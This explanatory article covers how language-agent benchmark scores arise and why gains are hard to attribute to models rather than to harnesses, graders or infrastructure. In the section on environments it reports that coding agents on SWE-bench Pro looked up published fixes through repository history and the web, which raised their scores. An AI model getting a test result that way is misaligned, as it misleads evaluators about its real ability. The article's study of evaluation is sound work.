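# How progress in language agents is measured, and why gains are hard to attribute

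## What a language agent is and what its benchmark score records

A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses the next action. Companies use these programs to fix software, search the web, handle customer requests and operate desktop applications. Developers compare agents mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The usual score is the percentage of tasks solved. Scores have risen fast since 2023, but it is often unclear why a particular score rose, because the model is only one of several things that affect it.

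A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a request by itself. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with a harness. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software that assembles the text the model receives (the context), runs the commands the model writes, keeps a memory of what happened, and determines when to retry or stop. A specific model in a specific harness forms an agent system. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by engineers at Anthropic, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and harness together.

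The agent system acts on an environment, such as a code repository, a terminal or a copy of a shop's database. The trajectory is the ordered record of every message, action and observation in one attempt. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. That decision can depend on what the grader checks. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Anthropic calls the program that starts the attempts and adds up the results the evaluation harness. It is part of the test, not the agent.

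### One attempt at one task

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In one of them, a user of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, had found that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used the variable `kern` before giving it a value. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presents this as an example of a well-made task. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that will decide the result.

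A very small harness is enough to attempt it. The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench wrote one called mini-SWE-agent, and on its page in the public index of Python packages, PyPI's *Nano SWE Agent*, they put its core at some 100 lines of code. Its only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. With this harness, an attempt on the SymPy task would go roughly as follows:

1. The harness writes the opening context: general instructions, the text of the issue, and the format in which commands must come.
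2. The model returns some reasoning and a command, perhaps a search for `kernS` across the repository.
3. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the list of messages. It sends the whole list back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats. Over the next steps the model's commands might open the file, reproduce the crash, change a few lines and run the failing example again.
5. The loop ends when a command prints an agreed completion marker, or when the attempt hits a limit on steps or cost.

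When a reply is badly formatted or a command runs too long, the harness adds an error message to the conversation and continues the attempt, as Gulati (2025) explains in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, runs the same basic cycle (Anthropic, *How the agent loop works*). Larger harnesses differ in how much their designers have added to it. SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gives the model special commands for searching and editing files. It discards any edit that contains a syntax error and prompts the model for another, and it shortens every observation older than the last five to a single line. The full record of a SWE-agent attempt therefore contains material that was no longer in the model's input, whereas in mini-SWE-agent the trajectory and the input are the same text. Other harnesses add long-term memory or separate planning stages, which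 frameworks such as CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents) classify.

At the end, the grading software receives a patch, a short file listing the lines to add and remove. It sets up a fresh copy of the project, applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed; for the SymPy issue, one checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the right expression. PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before the patch and must still pass. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks an unrelated function scores the same as no patch.

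### From 500 attempts to one percentage

Let x be 1 for a task whose tests all passed and 0 for any other. The pass rate is then

pass rate = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀₀) / 500

and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. Researchers also call this figure "% Resolved" or pass@1, the 1 standing for a single attempt per task. Two related measures use several attempts: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all of them do. They can lie far apart. An agent that solves a task three times in four has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of three successes.

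A task can score zero for several reasons. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* distinguishes patches that failed the tests, empty patches, and tasks where the software produced no result, perhaps because the patch did not apply, the container did not start or the run timed out. It also flags likely infrastructure failures, but these stay in the total, so a crash in the test infrastructure lowers the pass rate as much as a wrong repair.

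The grading software writes all of this to log files, but the headline figure does not include it. The file a developer submits for grading has three fields per task: the task's identifier, a label under the heading `model_name_or_path`, and the patch. It has no field for the harness, the number of steps or the money spent.

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times each on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The runs used 226 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 710,000 per attempt. At that average, a three-digit leaderboard score based on 500 attempts summarizes about 355 million tokens.

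Two runs of an agent may have the same pass rate even though they solved partly different tasks. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the average pass rate varied little from run to run, but the results on individual tasks changed considerably.

Scores on *SWE-bench Verified* can come from different harnesses and even different sets of tasks, and leaderboards differ in how much detail they give about the systems they rank. The main SWE-bench leaderboard for the Verified set accepts anything from a simple loop to systems that generate several candidate patches and review them. Its maintainers also run a "bash only" comparison, in which every model works inside mini-SWE-agent. They warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of this harness are not necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses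 the model's built-in format for calling tools. HAL, a Princeton project, lists the agent and the model in separate columns on its Verified leaderboard. The research group Epoch AI reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it could validate on its own machines.

### Agents and their benchmarks since 2022

Much of the design of today's language agents goes back to ReAct, a method Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Tests at the time were modest. For example, WebShop, also from 2022, simulated online shopping from product search to checkout.

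SWE-bench followed in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of them (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*). A retrieval program put relevant code into the prompt, and the model wrote a patch directly rather than working in a loop.

In 2024 SWE-agent solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%, against a previous best of 3.8%. The earlier score came from Claude 3 Opus with retrieval, and the new one came from GPT-4 Turbo in the SWE-agent harness. Because both the model and the software around it had changed, the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the gain. Later comparisons have the same problem.

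OpenAI released the Verified set in August 2024. To build it, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people on each, and dropped every task in which any reviewer saw a serious flaw in the issue text or the tests. With the same harness, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the remaining tasks. The score roughly doubled because OpenAI had changed the tasks.

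Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic describes a climb from 40% to over 80% on Verified within a year. Shi and colleagues count more than 200 new agent benchmarks since 2024. On 13 of the 54 they ran, the best models scored above 90%, leaving little room to measure further gains.

Besides SWE-bench Verified, four benchmarks come up often in research on measuring agents. SWE-bench Pro has the same format but harder tasks. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and often require changes to several files and hours of work for a human programmer. Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line and a complete technical job, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. GAIA contains questions that people find conceptually simple but that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In tau-bench (τ-bench), the agent works in customer service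 for a shop or an airline. A second model plays the customer, and the agent has to use the company's tools without breaking its policies.

### What a gap of four points can mean

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this example in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* to argue that the scores alone do not establish what the evaluators compared. If the scores were percentages of 500 tasks, the models would have solved 310 and 290. The difference of 20 is a net figure, so their results could differ on just 20 tasks or on as many as 400, with 210 solved only by the first model and 190 only by the second.

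People most often take such a gap to mean that the model with 62 is better. To support that conclusion, both models must have run in the same harness, with the same environment, grader and budget. The harness must match in detail, because harnesses differ in how they lay out past steps for the model, what they drop when the context is full, and whether they repair a malformed command or reject it. Any of these can change what happens next in an attempt. Even then, the conclusion holds only for that setup. Zhu and colleagues compare it to testing two wing shapes in a wind tunnel, where the measurements are sound but specific to the test conditions.

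The gap may also reflect a difference between two complete agent systems, each with a harness that its developers tuned for its model. Customers choosing a product want this comparison. The harnesses can differ because they are part of what evaluators are comparing, but the tasks, grader and resource limits stay the same. Such a result does not show which model is better, because the harnesses may account for some or all of the gap.

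Suppose model A scores 62 in its harness a, and model B scores 58 in its harness b. These scores don't show how B would do in harness a. If B scored 55 there, A would lead by 7 points in that harness, and harness a would be 3 points worse for B than its own. If B scored 65 there, it would lead A by 3 points, and the first system's whole lead would come from its harness. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a leaderboard that shows each model only in its own harness, which is why Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to declare in advance what they are comparing. They treat it as a separate question whether either kind of conclusion holds under different conditions, such as another budget or, for a conclusion about a model, another harness.

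Finally, the two scores may come from different dates, with 58 as last year's record and 62 as this year's. People then tend to treat the gap as progress in the field, but that conclusion requires more than a fair comparison of two entries. The tasks and grading must be the same at both dates, the newer model's training data must not have included the solutions, a bigger budget must not explain the gain, and the improvement should also appear in work outside the benchmark.

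In February 2026, after the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI stopped reporting the score. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported faulty tests in some of the tasks that models often failed, and signs that every leading model OpenAI examined had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI concluded that further gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development.

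## Frameworks that describe agents by their parts

When a new agent scores higher than an old one, finding out which parts changed requires agreed names for those parts, which the field lacked in 2023. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) complained that agents had succeeded in practice but each paper described them in its own terms, such as "tool use", "grounding" or "actions", which made it hard to compare agents or follow how designs were changing. The Princeton researchers, including Shunyu Yao, who had introduced ReAct, proposed a common scheme called CoALA.

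### An earlier complaint in psychology

Psychologists had faced a similar problem fifty years earlier. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also studied human problem solving, commented on the papers at a symposium on experimental psychology. He thought the papers excellent but doubted that such studies would ever combine into a coherent whole. He listed 59 phenomena experimenters had discovered, each with at least one follow-up study he knew of, and 24 either-or questions that drove the research, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel. The questions never seemed to be settled. One effect in listening had led to hundreds of papers over 18 years, and a new article had just offered another explanation.

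Newell attributed much of the trouble to people using different methods for the same task. An experimenter who averages over methods may find a pattern that no subject produced. For example, if some people learn an item all at once on the second trial and others on the fifth, the group average rises smoothly, although nobody learned gradually. Theories also tended to describe memories and basic operations without the control structure, the rules that determine which operation comes next. As long as those rules were missing, someone could always propose another account of how the subjects had done the task.

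Newell proposed three remedies: build models complete enough to perform the task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or write a single program that performs many different experimental tasks. He spent much of his later career on the last idea, which led to an architecture called Soar, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015).

Agent benchmarks have the same difficulty identifying methods. In a pass rate, an attempt that traced a bug to its cause counts the same as one that guessed the fix, and much of the control structure is in the harness, which a leaderboard may not describe. Newell's essay is a precedent for CoALA, but Sumers and colleagues draw on his work on production systems and Soar rather than on the essay's argument.

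### Language models as production systems

A production system is a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. In an example by Newell and Herbert Simon, one rule turns on a furnace if the temperature is below 70°F and the furnace is off. If the temperature is below 32°F, another rule calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater. At 20°F with the furnace off, both rules apply, so the system also needs control flow, a way of choosing which rule runs.

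Soar keeps its rules in long-term memory and compares their conditions with its working memory, which holds current goals and perceptions. In each cycle, some rules propose and rank possible actions, and Soar carries out the highest-ranked one, which may affect the outside world or Soar's own memory. Architectures like Soar lost popularity because they needed many hand-written rules and worked only where logical statements could describe the situation.

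The earliest production systems rewrote strings of symbols, with rules such as XYZ → XWZ. Sumers and colleagues point out that a language model does something similar. Given a prompt X, it adds a continuation Y:

X → X Y, with probability P(Y | X)

It can therefore serve as a production system whose rules come from training and whose choices are random. Prompting methods then become sequences of rewrites. With Q for a question, A for an answer, O for a retrieved document and C for a critique:

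- direct answering: Q → Q A
- answering with retrieval: Q → Q O → Q O A
- self-critique: Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A

In the retrieval sequence, a search program performs the first rewrite and the model performs the second. Something outside the model has to determine that order, and in a language agent the harness does this. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has a limit. People can read a hand-written rule, but they can't read a model's "rules" the same way because these are spread over billions of parameters.

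### How CoALA describes an agent

CoALA describes an agent by its memory, its actions and its procedure for making decisions. Working memory holds what the agent needs in the current cycle, such as its goal, recent observations and intermediate reasoning. It is a data structure that persists between calls to the model, and the harness builds each prompt from some part of it. Long-term memory has three forms:

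- Episodic memory stores experience, such as the trajectories of earlier attempts.
- Semantic memory stores facts about the world and about the agent itself.
- Procedural memory stores how to do things. Part of it is implicit in the model's weights, and part is explicit in the agent's code.

The designer has to supply some procedural memory at the start, whereas the other two can begin empty or be absent.

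External actions, which CoALA calls grounding, affect a robot's surroundings, a person or another agent in conversation, or a digital environment such as a website. Internal actions differ in how they use memory. Retrieval copies information from long-term into working memory. Reasoning uses the model to update working memory based on its current contents. Learning writes to long-term memory, which can mean saving a note, retraining the model, or rewriting the agent's own code.

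The decision cycle connects these parts. In its planning stage, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, and either selects one or rejects them all and tries again. It then executes the chosen action, takes in any new observation, and starts over. On the SymPy bug from the previous section, an agent running a full cycle might propose three repairs, have the model rate them, and apply the best one. Most agents at the time proposed a single action and carried it out.

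Sumers and colleagues place five well-known agents in the scheme. All of them have some procedural memory, so the table lists only the long-term memory that each agent can write to.

| Agent | Writable long-term memory | External actions | Internal actions | Decision steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | none | physical | none | evaluate |
| ReAct | none | digital | reason | propose |
| Voyager | procedural | digital | reason, retrieve, learn | propose |
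| Generative Agents | episodic, semantic | digital, other agents | reason, retrieve, learn | propose |
| Tree of Thoughts | none | digital (submits an answer) | reason | propose, evaluate, select |

SayCan controls a kitchen robot with 551 fixed skills, such as "find the apple". It doesn't need to propose actions because every skill is already a candidate, and it rates each one by combining the language model's score with a learned estimate of the skill's value. Voyager plays Minecraft and saves the programs it writes as skills, so later programs can call earlier ones. Generative Agents are characters in a simulated world. They record events, draw general conclusions from them ("I like to ski now") and use those to plan their day. Tree of Thoughts solves puzzles by searching over partial solutions and going back when one looks unpromising.

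The table shows differences between agents that were hard to see in the original papers' differing terms. For example, Voyager stores a great deal in memory but considers only one action at a time, while Tree of Thoughts uses lengthy deliberation and saves nothing afterwards. Sumers and colleagues use such gaps to suggest untried designs.

### From classifying parts to measuring them

Under CoALA, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, the two coding harnesses from the previous section, would both go in ReAct's row, since neither writes to a long-term memory and both propose one command at a time. Yet SWE-agent has several features that mini-SWE-agent lacks, such as its check on edits. CoALA has a place for each of these features but gives no way to work out how much any of them adds to a score.

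This is consistent with CoALA's purpose, which was to organize designs and suggest new ones. Sumers and colleagues compare it to the Markov decision process, which gave reinforcement learning common terms like "state" and "reward". The software OpenAI Gym later turned those terms into a standard interface for experiments, and Sumers and colleagues wanted something similar for language agents. To support measurement, a framework needs parts that researchers can change one at a time, a way to estimate the effect of each change, and boundaries between parts that stay the same when the model changes.

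CoALA's procedural memory shows why the choice of parts matters. It includes both the model's weights and the agent's code, so installing a new model and rewriting the retry rules are both changes to procedural memory. Someone trying to explain a score most wants to tell these two changes apart. A later survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), separates them by writing the model's weights as θ and the harness as Σ = (p, m, 𝒯, g), where m is memory and 𝒯 is the tools. An improvement to the harness changes Σ while θ stays the same. This is close to an experiment in which a researcher holds θ fixed, changes one component of Σ and compares the scores.

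*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) goes further and makes components into switches. It takes planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, citing CoALA as its source, and defines an agent for every on-off combination, which gives 2⁵ = 32. If f(C) is the pass rate with the set of components C switched on, then adding memory (M) to that set changes the score by

f(C ∪ {M}) − f(C)

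Memory can be added to 16 different sets of the other components, and its effect may differ from one set to another. Measuring all 16 effects is expensive. A single run of the 32 agents on 500 tasks would use about 11 billion tokens, based on the average use that Shi and colleagues recorded, and a sixth component would double that.

Turning a category into a switch also narrows it. In this experiment, planning is an instruction to divide the task into sub-goals, and reflection is a prompt for self-evaluation after each step. In CoALA, planning is a stage of the decision cycle and could equally be a tree search written in code. If the instruction had no effect, tree search might still have one. The paper also matches its switches to four modules (profiling, reasoning, memory and self-regulation) that differ from CoALA's divisions, and it puts structured reasoning under two of them.

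An unclear boundary between an agent and its environment makes scores hard to compare, even when the model stays the same. Sumers and colleagues draw this boundary according to what the agent controls. They treat the live Wikipedia site as part of the environment because other people can edit it, but they count an offline copy that only the agent can change as internal memory. By the same test, running code on a virtual machine inside the agent is reasoning, and running it on an outside machine is grounding. The test is hard to apply to SWE-bench, where the agent controls its own copy of a repository but the benchmark treats that copy as the environment. Sumers and colleagues let practitioners choose either framing if they are consistent. That is enough for classifying agents, but comparing scores also requires both teams to choose the same framing. Otherwise, one team will credit to its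 agent what the other counts as a test condition.

*SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the grader as one of an agent's components, along with the model, the system prompt, and the code that handles tool calls and extracts answers. Most benchmarks keep the grader separate from the agent, since otherwise a more lenient grader could be mistaken for a better agent.

### Knowledge that should not fade

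Roynard (2026) argues in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* that CoALA names semantic and episodic memory but does not specify how they should differ in changing over time. For example, an agent might have stored a research finding about a training method and the fact that a user corrected the agent yesterday. The finding should stay until better evidence replaces it, and even then the agent should keep the old version on record. The memory of the correction can fade unless it turns out to be part of a pattern. Roynard's example of the problem is NornicDB, a database that gives semantic memories a half-life of 69 days, even though a paper's results do not become less true over that time.

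In place of CoALA's division, Roynard proposes four layers, each with its own rule for how its contents persist. Knowledge stays until a newer claim replaces it, memory decays, wisdom (lessons about what works) changes once enough evidence accumulates, and intelligence exists only while the model is running. The line between knowledge and wisdom is not sharp, because one observation can produce an entry in both. For example, the finding that a training setting causes instability is knowledge, and the advice to avoid that setting is wisdom. Roynard concedes that a single layer with labels for stability and source would also work.

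The proposal includes a small test, which is unusual for a scheme of this kind. Roynard took 80 questions about contradictions and the order of events from BEAM, a benchmark for long-term memory. In one condition, each question went to either a knowledge store or a memory store, depending on its type. In the other, all questions went to a single store. Accuracy was 46.3% with separate stores and 33.4% with one, a gain of 12.8 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 4 to 22).

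However, the gain depended on perfect sorting. The program that directed the questions used the benchmark's own category labels, which an agent in use would not have. When Roynard replaced it with a keyword-based sorter in a trial on two conversations, the separate stores scored 12.5 points lower than the single one. The test also combined question sorting with different storage rules, so it could not separate their effects. It shows how a dispute over categories can be tested by comparing scores, but so far only on a small sample.

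### Memory, skills and protocols as work moved out of the model

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader scheme, which classifies components by the work they take over from the model. It starts from Donald Norman's idea that tools often change a task instead of making the person who does it more capable. A shopping list, for example, lets shoppers read what to buy, which is easier than remembering it, but does not improve their memory.

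In this framework, memory stores information that has to last beyond one session. Skills are files of instructions or code for a type of task, and they save the model from working out a procedure each time. Protocols set the format for communicating with tools, users and other agents. For example, the Model Context Protocol specifies how software describes its tools and how an agent calls them, so the model doesn't have to guess. The harness contains all three and adds functions that CoALA barely covers, including human approval, logging, permissions and the division of limited context space.

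The two schemes sometimes classify the same component differently. Reflexion is an agent that writes down lessons from failed attempts and reads them before trying again. Sumers and colleagues class these notes as semantic memory because they state facts, such as that a kitchen has no dishwasher. Zhou and colleagues class them as episodic because they come from particular attempts. Both readings are reasonable, but a researcher comparing the benefits of episodic and semantic memory across published agents would get different answers depending on which review's labels they used.

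Zhou and colleagues also describe how the parts depend on one another. Records of past attempts become material for new skills, and using a skill creates new records. A false entry in memory can therefore lead to a bad skill, which then adds more bad records to memory. Memory, skills and tool descriptions also share limited space in the context. When the context is nearly full, switching memory on pushes out other content, so an experiment meant to measure the effect of memory will also partly measure the effect of losing that content.

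They recognize that, as a result, a better harness appears on benchmarks only as a higher pass rate, which doesn't show where the gain came from. They propose, as future work, removing components one at a time, and keeping a harness fixed while changing the model to see whether the harness's benefits carry over. Their claim that many of the largest gains in reliability come from outside the model is based on a survey of how agents are built, and not all controlled comparisons support it.

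### Whether components last as models improve

Sumers and colleagues doubted that their components would stay important. They imagined a future model, "GPT-N", that could hold its whole long-term memory in a very long context and simulate proposing and evaluating actions there. Its successor might do all of this inside its neural network, with no visible steps. They thought these extreme cases unlikely any time soon, but expected smaller versions of the same effect, such as longer contexts reducing the need for long-term memory. They advised developers in the meantime to write code sparingly, for general algorithms, such as tree search, that make up for a model's weaknesses.

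Three years later, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), of EPFL and Apple, tested that kind of machinery on much stronger models in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They used MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions with human results for comparison. Harnesses for such tasks had grown elaborate, with search trees and teams of specialized agents. The researchers rebuilt the main types of component in one codebase and compared them with the same model, hardware and time limit.

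The study first compared two ways of giving the model access to the computer. In the chat version, the model received a description of the task and data and had to return a complete program, with another try if the program crashed. In the other version, it worked in a coding environment where it could read and write files and run commands. Switching to the coding environment had the largest effect in the study and greatly improved the strongest models' results.

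Brilliantov and colleagues compared four ways of searching for better solutions over 24 hours. The widest gap between any two was 2.7 percentile points, with a confidence interval that included zero. They then removed the search program and let the model work in one long session, reminding it to continue whenever it stopped. This simple agent, Malena, won medals more often than any of the search methods. On a set of 14 tasks, it won a medal in 55.7% of runs. With helper agents added, the figure was 45.2%, a difference within the margin of error. With three agents that could send each other messages, it was 33.3%.

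Malena also matched or beat four published harnesses with every leading model tested. One of the older designs had a higher average than Malena only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and the margins of error overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models to work as coding agents has replaced what designers used to build by hand. The results fit that explanation, but the models differ in many ways besides their agent training, so the comparisons do not isolate the cause.

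Malena still has a harness, which gives the model file access, a command line, background jobs, a way to check the remaining time and a prompt to keep going. Only the code that told the model how to search became unnecessary. Version 2 of mini-SWE-agent made a similar but smaller change by switching to the model's built-in tool calls.

A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described the same pattern. A model update can make a system better or worse without any change to the code, and can make mechanisms built around the old model's weaknesses unnecessary. Rules written for a weaker model may hold back a stronger one. The developer expected context management and fast verification to remain useful after the next model release. This is one person's experience, but it agrees with Zhou and colleagues, who see the boundary moving in both directions. A model that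 reliably produces well-formed output needs less checking by the harness, while a richer harness requires a model that can work with its permissions and formats.

Evidence also suggests that strong models still benefit from having a script carry out procedures they could in principle follow themselves. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran a general agent based on OpenAI's Codex, with the same code and tools, on Terminal-Bench, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored below an agent designed for that benchmark, even with the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Rodionov then had a short script, instead of the model, decide when to reset. This closed part of the gap, even though the script followed a convention already in the agent's instructions.

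ARC-AGI-3 and MLE-bench are very different tests, so this does not contradict the findings on Malena. Both sets of results fit the view that developers will keep redesigning harnesses as models improve without being able to do away with them. But they make it hard to speak of a component's value in general. To find out whether newer models have absorbed a component, researchers need at least four scores, from an older and a newer model, each with and without it:

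[f(new, with) − f(new, without)] − [f(old, with) − f(old, without)]

A negative result means that the newer model gains less from the component. The results for hand-built workflows on MLE-bench suggest this pattern. Access to a coding environment, by contrast, helped the DeepSeek V4 models more than it had helped their earlier preview versions. Better models can thus make one part of a harness redundant and another more valuable. Anyone who uses an effect measured with last year's model to explain this year's score may get its size, or even its sign, wrong.

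## What changes a score when the model stays the same

Researchers testing a harness deliberately change one part of it. Scores can also change by accident, because every attempt depends on software and machines that the evaluator may not control or even record. In the attempt on SymPy's `kernS` bug from the first section, for example, events between the harness's first request and the final tests can turn a success into a failure, or a failure into a success, for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to fix the bug.

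### Requests, replies and the inference engine

The harness first sends the issue text to the company that hosts the model, and that company can reject the request before the model sees it. Azure OpenAI, for example, may block requests under its own content policy. Zhu and colleagues note that an evaluator who records only final answers may count a blocked request as a failed task.

Hosts also lose or damage replies. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) tested several downloadable models on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, running each model through different hosting companies, and found that every model's score depended on the host. Some hosts returned rate-limit errors, which the researchers counted as failures if retries did not help, and others returned empty or truncated text. Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the correct setting for how long GPT-OSS should reason,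 so the model scored the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with established models, which is a problem because people most want scores for new models. An agent needs a usable reply at every step, whereas GPQA needs only one per question, so an agent has more chances to encounter these faults, although a harness that retries will recover from many of them.

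The format of the request can also affect the score. MiniMax, a model developer, reported a score 23 points higher on tau-bench through its own API (the interface other software uses to call the model) than through the widely used ChatCompletions format. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. Both companies were measuring their own products, but an outside evaluator who uses one format for every model may still put some models at a disadvantage.

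A model or its API can change while the model's name stays the same. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind HAL, that some providers swapped the weights served at an endpoint without notice. By default, the routing service OpenRouter could serve copies of a model with differently rounded weights under one name. When OpenAI removed the `stop` setting for o3 and o4-mini, several harnesses broke.

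An inference engine runs the model's weights, and popular engines such as vLLM and SGLang can produce different text from the same weights and input. One cause is rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the hardware and with how many other requests the engine is handling at once. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the result can change which one the engine picks.

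*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same task from Django, a web framework. Both runs used temperature 0, a setting at which the model should always choose the most likely token. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same. Then one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

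Temperature can also change the average score. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 cut the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 31.4% to 20.4%. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0 made no significant difference for Devstral-2, another coding model. An evaluator who sets every model to 0 to make results repeatable may therefore lower one model's score by 11 points, and the results will still vary between runs.

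### Instructions, memory and tools

The system prompt comes from the harness. Epoch AI's prompt for SWE-bench Verified includes an instruction not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might rename the function `kernS` to something clearer throughout the project and update the tests to match. The code could be good, but the grader's own tests would still call `kernS` and fail.

Sometimes the harness's instructions contradict the benchmark's. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they cannot find the information. The harness that HAL used told them to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then used the answer field to explain why they were abstaining, which lowered their accuracy.

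Harnesses also differ in how much of the procedure they lay out. Zhu and colleagues compare smolagents, whose prompt includes worked examples and a routine for planning and replanning, with the function-calling benchmark BFCL, whose prompt mostly specifies the format of a call. A routine can lead an agent to act before looking at earlier results. The evaluation group METR (2026) gave agents a task that limited how many times they could query a function. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a script that used up most of the queries without printing the results. A harness that ran one query at a time and showed the model each result would have prevented this mistake.

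The record of a long attempt may not fit in the context. One harness drops the oldest messages, another replaces them with a summary, and a third stores them for later retrieval. If the harness drops the command output that located the bug, the model has to find the bug again or guess. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, cites an analysis by Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, that attributed 35.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures on that benchmark to context overflow. That figure does not measure how many of those tasks the model would have solved with a better memory policy, since some attempts might have failed later for another reason.

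A model needs a schema, a machine-readable description of a tool's arguments, to use that tool, and providers accept different schemas. OpenAI's strict mode requires a schema to mark every argument as required and to forbid extra ones, while Gemini supports only part of a common standard. A tool that accepts an open-ended set of arguments may therefore need a narrower definition, or a separate one for each provider, so two models in nominally the same harness may get different tools. The number of tools can also matter. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100% with the same model.

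Some providers return tool calls as structured data. With others, a parser must find the call in the model's text, and the right parser often depends on the model. If the parser misses a valid command, the command doesn't run. Harnesses have different rules for whether to then repair the call, ask for another or give up. These rules affect most attempts. In HAL's logs for two science benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without at least one failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Agents that recovered from a failed call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. That may be partly because errors are easier to fix on easier tasks.

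### The environment and its limits

The commands then act on an environment, which may change between runs. In BrowseComp, an agent answers questions by searching the live web, so two models tested a month apart may find different pages. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. A benchmark can also depend on the web by accident. In CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code of published papers, one task became impossible because a dataset's download link stopped working. Across CORE-Bench and two other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one problem with the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. They did not establish that these problems caused the failures.

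An agent can also score higher when its environment gives it access to the answers. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, tested two models on SWE-bench Pro before and after hiding the repositories' version history and restricting internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Before the restrictions, the agents had often looked up the published fix.

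Time limits also apply to grading, after the agent has finished. Morph describes a July 2026 report that SWE-bench Pro's grading software had a default limit of 60 seconds when run locally. Test suites for Go and JavaScript projects often take longer. When one did, the software wrote no result and counted the task as unsolved, without showing an error. The proposed fix raises the limit to an hour.

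The most careful measurements concern hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down any container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) that exceeded this amount even briefly, while the leaderboard's host allowed short peaks.

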